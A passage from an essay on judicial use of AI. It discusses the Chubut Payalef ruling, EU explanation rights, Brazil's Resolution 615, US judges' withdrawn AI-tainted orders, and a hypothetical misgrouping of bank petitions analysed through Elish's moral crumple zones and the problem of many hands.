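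Estefanía held that the judge should have stated in the judgment what help he had asked for. The leftover line showed that his supervision had been poor at best, and the names in the text suggested that he had given the tool personal data. She thought he had probably delegated the decision. The appeal court ordered a new trial before another judge and barred the prosecution from using the new trial to show videos it had failed to show at the first.

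Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed this on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Both courts applied the province's AI rules, the Poder Judicial de Chubut's *Directivas para el Uso Ético y Responsable de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025), which require judges to review AI output and forbid them to delegate decisions. The highest court agreed that these rules bind judges. But it held that breaking them doesn't in itself invalidate a judgment, because the province's code of criminal procedure allows annulment only for a substantial breach of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party.

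The highest court also disagreed about what an appeal court may examine. Deliberation is secret, and in its view this secrecy covers the tools a judge uses as well as the books he reads. An appeal court reviews the reasons the judge gives. If it can't reconstruct how he wrote them, that doesn't prove that a machine decided for him. The highest court sent the case back to the appeal court, with new members, to decide the defence's original complaints, but did not rule that the evidence was sufficient.

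This protects judges from appeals based on suspicion alone. But the same decision requires human control to be "real, critical and prior", and it is hard to see how a party could prove a breach if the judge's working methods are secret. That leaves mainly disciplinary bodies to enforce the rule. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*, the highest court reportedly opened an ethics investigation after the annulment. A better compromise might be to let an appeal court inspect the usage log in confidence when a party can point to a concrete sign of delegation to AI, such as a leftover line from the AI tool or an invented citation.

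### Annulment for AI use or for bad reasons

One can separate the two grounds by asking whether the complaint would succeed if a human assistant had written the passage. A judgment that relies on an invented precedent is defective whether a person or a model invented it, but using a model to improve the wording of a sound paragraph doesn't make that paragraph defective.

The Esquel judgment seems to have had a defect of the first kind. The second appeal judge, Martín Zacchino, noticed that the section with the leftover line said the camera footage had been shown at the trial, when it had not. A false statement about key evidence can matter a great deal, even if the judge typed every word himself. The highest court did not discuss this error, but the defence had complained that the footage was not shown, so the new panel can still consider the point.

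Other Argentine courts have made similar distinctions in 2026. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* reports that an appeal court in Azul annulled a family court's ruling because the ruling rested on false citations. An appeal court in Morón considered a written appeal in which a lawyer had left fragments of an AI chat. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the court held that using AI is not in itself a ground of nullity and that the consequences depend on the strength of the arguments and on actual harm.

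This approach is fairer to the winning side, which would otherwise lose a correct judgment because of how the judge wrote it. Annulling every judgment that shows traces of AI would also mostly punish judges who forget to delete those traces.

If a judge delegates a decision by letting a model choose the winner and signing without reading, the parties haven't received a judge's decision, even if the reasons are excellent. An appeal court that looks only at the reasons can't detect this, and the reasons reveal less as models write better. This is the strongest point in favour of the Esquel appeal court's ruling. It supports a duty to record how the judge used AI, but not a presumption that a judge who used it has delegated the decision.

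### Rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR entitles such a person to understand which of their data the system used and how. Disclosing a complex formula isn't enough, because hardly anyone could follow it. It may be enough to explain how far different data, such as a higher income, would have changed the result.

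The court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A similar procedure would have answered part of Loomis's complaint, because a judge could have examined the method without making it public.

Showing how different data would change the result is a suitable way to explain a score. For a language model's draft, a court could move the customer's refusal from page 140 to page 1 and see whether the suggested outcome changes. It would have to run each version perhaps 20 times, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

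This right under the GDPR will not apply to most judgments, because even after SCHUFA it doesn't cover decisions by a judge who really examines the file. EU and national law can also restrict the right in order to protect court proceedings and judicial independence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more judgments, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on a high-risk system's output. Someone who faces legal or similarly significant effects from the decision, and believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A judgment should already contain the main elements, but a losing party could also learn whether the system summarised the file or proposed that she should lose. Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used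 to make or assist decisions about them, which is much closer to mandatory notice than the Brazilian rules are.

These rights have gaps. A tool exempted from the high-risk class, for instance because its task is "preparatory", is also exempt from Article 86. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027. An explanation also doesn't change the judgment, and because Article 86 sets no deadline for providing one, it could arrive after the time for an appeal has passed.

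### The judge, the staff, the court and the supplier

Rules on AI in courts place responsibility on the judge who signs. Under Resolution 615, judges remain fully responsible for their decisions and for the information in them. Chubut's highest court took the same position. Spain's judicial council requires judges to personally conduct a complete and critical review, according to La Voz de Galicia's *El TSXG investiga a un abogado por usar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a report on a lawyer's 24 suspect citations. In South Africa, Judge Ingrid Opperman wrote in FJL v TGO that responsibility for accuracy "in all respects rests with the author", according to ITWeb.

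A Brazilian judge who is "fully responsible" for a decision is still personally liable for damages only for intent or fraud, or for refusing or delaying a required step without good reason. A judge who reads a draft carelessly is therefore not normally liable. The customer can appeal, and the disciplinary authorities can act, as they did in Balsas, but neither an appeal nor disciplinary action will compensate her for two years without her money.

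Errors in the orders judges sign often come from their staff. In July 2025, two US federal judges had to withdraw orders with serious errors, and that October they explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained false quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. An intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes with an order that misquoted the law and named people who were not parties. His clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it.

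Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals then put his AI policy in writing, while Wingate introduced a check by a second clerk and had copies of all cited cases attached to each draft. Neither judge left the blame with the junior person, and these changes were more useful than punishing an intern. In both cases, lawyers noticed errors they could look up. They would have found it much harder to spot a fact missing from a summary that only the judge's staff had seen.

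The court administration chooses the tool, sets its threshold and decides how many cases each judge should finish. Article 39 of Resolution 615 requires courts to publish each system's performance, its risks of error and the names of those responsible for it. The national committee monitors breaches, but under Article 40 it does so "without disciplinary character" and can only refer them to the competent authority.

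Suppliers have the least direct relationship with the litigants. Brazilian courts must require them by contract to protect data and can demand external audits, but Resolution 615 has no rule on who pays when a supplier's error makes someone lose a case. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who only lost a lawsuit.

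### A wrong grouping that becomes a wrong judgment

Suppose a court builds its own tool to group petitions that score at least 0.97 for similarity. The administration then lowers the threshold to 0.95 to meet an automation target, and nobody tests the change on real files.

The tool now puts 400 petitions into a group about whether banks may require customers to buy insurance with a loan. That is the dispute in 392 of them. In the other eight, the customers used the same template but say they never signed anything. The bank customer is one of the eight. Her petition scores 0.951, so the old threshold would have kept it out of the group.

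The software attaches a standard draft that dismisses the claim. An assistant opens ten of the 400 petitions, finds them all alike and tells the judge that the group is fine. A random sample of ten has an 82% chance of including none of the eight. The judge signs 80 judgments a day for a week, which leaves six minutes for each if he does nothing else. The judgment in the customer's case says that she accepted the insurance as part of her loan and doesn't mention the signature.

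She can find the tool in the public register, but nothing in the judgment shows that it was used in her case. Her lawyer can challenge the judgment without proving that it was. He asks the judge to address the alleged forgery and, when the judge refuses, appeals. The appeal court annuls the judgment because it ignores her main argument, without having to consider whether the lower court used AI.

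The seven other customers are worse off. If one in four of the eight appeals, two get their judgments corrected and six don't. Only the court can find those six, because no one else knows who was in the group. At three minutes per petition, checking all 400 would take 20 hours. Resolution 615 doesn't expressly require the court to check them or to write to the people affected. Once their judgments are final, these customers normally have two years to ask a court to set the judgments aside, on narrow grounds and provided they find out in time.

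| Who | Contribution to the error | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Signed without opening the petition | Correcting the judgment, and discipline if this is a habit |
| Assistant | Checked ten petitions and vouched for 400 | Telling the judge how many he had opened |
| Administration | Lowered the threshold without a test | Finding the other seven cases and paying for the correction |
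| The court's developers | Built a measure that can miss a decisive sentence | Documenting this weakness and fixing the tool |

Under the usual rule, only the first row counts. If the court had bought the tool, the supplier would take the developers' place, and the supplier's duties would depend on the contract.

### Elish's argument and the problem of many hands

Blaming only the judge would fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to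 fly by hand. Automation had given them little practice at doing this in such conditions, and they made mistakes. Public attention went to those mistakes and away from the design that had left the pilots unprepared.

The judge in the example is in a similar position. He didn't choose the threshold, nobody told him it had changed, and the court expected him to finish 400 cases in a week. If the court reprimands him and leaves the threshold at 0.95, the next judge will sign the same kind of mistake. Green warns of the same danger, that human review can shield a flawed tool.

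But the judge had more control than Elish's argument may suggest. Unlike a pilot with seconds to react, a judge can refuse to sign. The customer wrote on page 2 of her petition that she had never signed the contract, and reading two pages takes four minutes. A judge who didn't have to answer for skipping those pages would have less reason to read the next petition.

Dividing responsibility also creates what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a result, each can blame the others. Here the judge relied on the assistant, the assistant on the tool, the developers on the administration, and the administration on the judge to make the final decision. All four excuses are partly true, and a customer disputing monthly bank charges can't be expected to work out who is responsible.

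The best answer is to let the customer turn to the court for a correction and to the state for compensation, without having to prove who made the mistake. The court should then inquire internally into who could have prevented it and divide the responsibility among them. Brazilian law only partly allows this. The state is in principle liable for harm caused by its officials, but the courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to judgments. The internal inquiry would also need a dated record of who lowered the threshold and why, which Resolution 615 doesn't expressly require for a low-risk tool.
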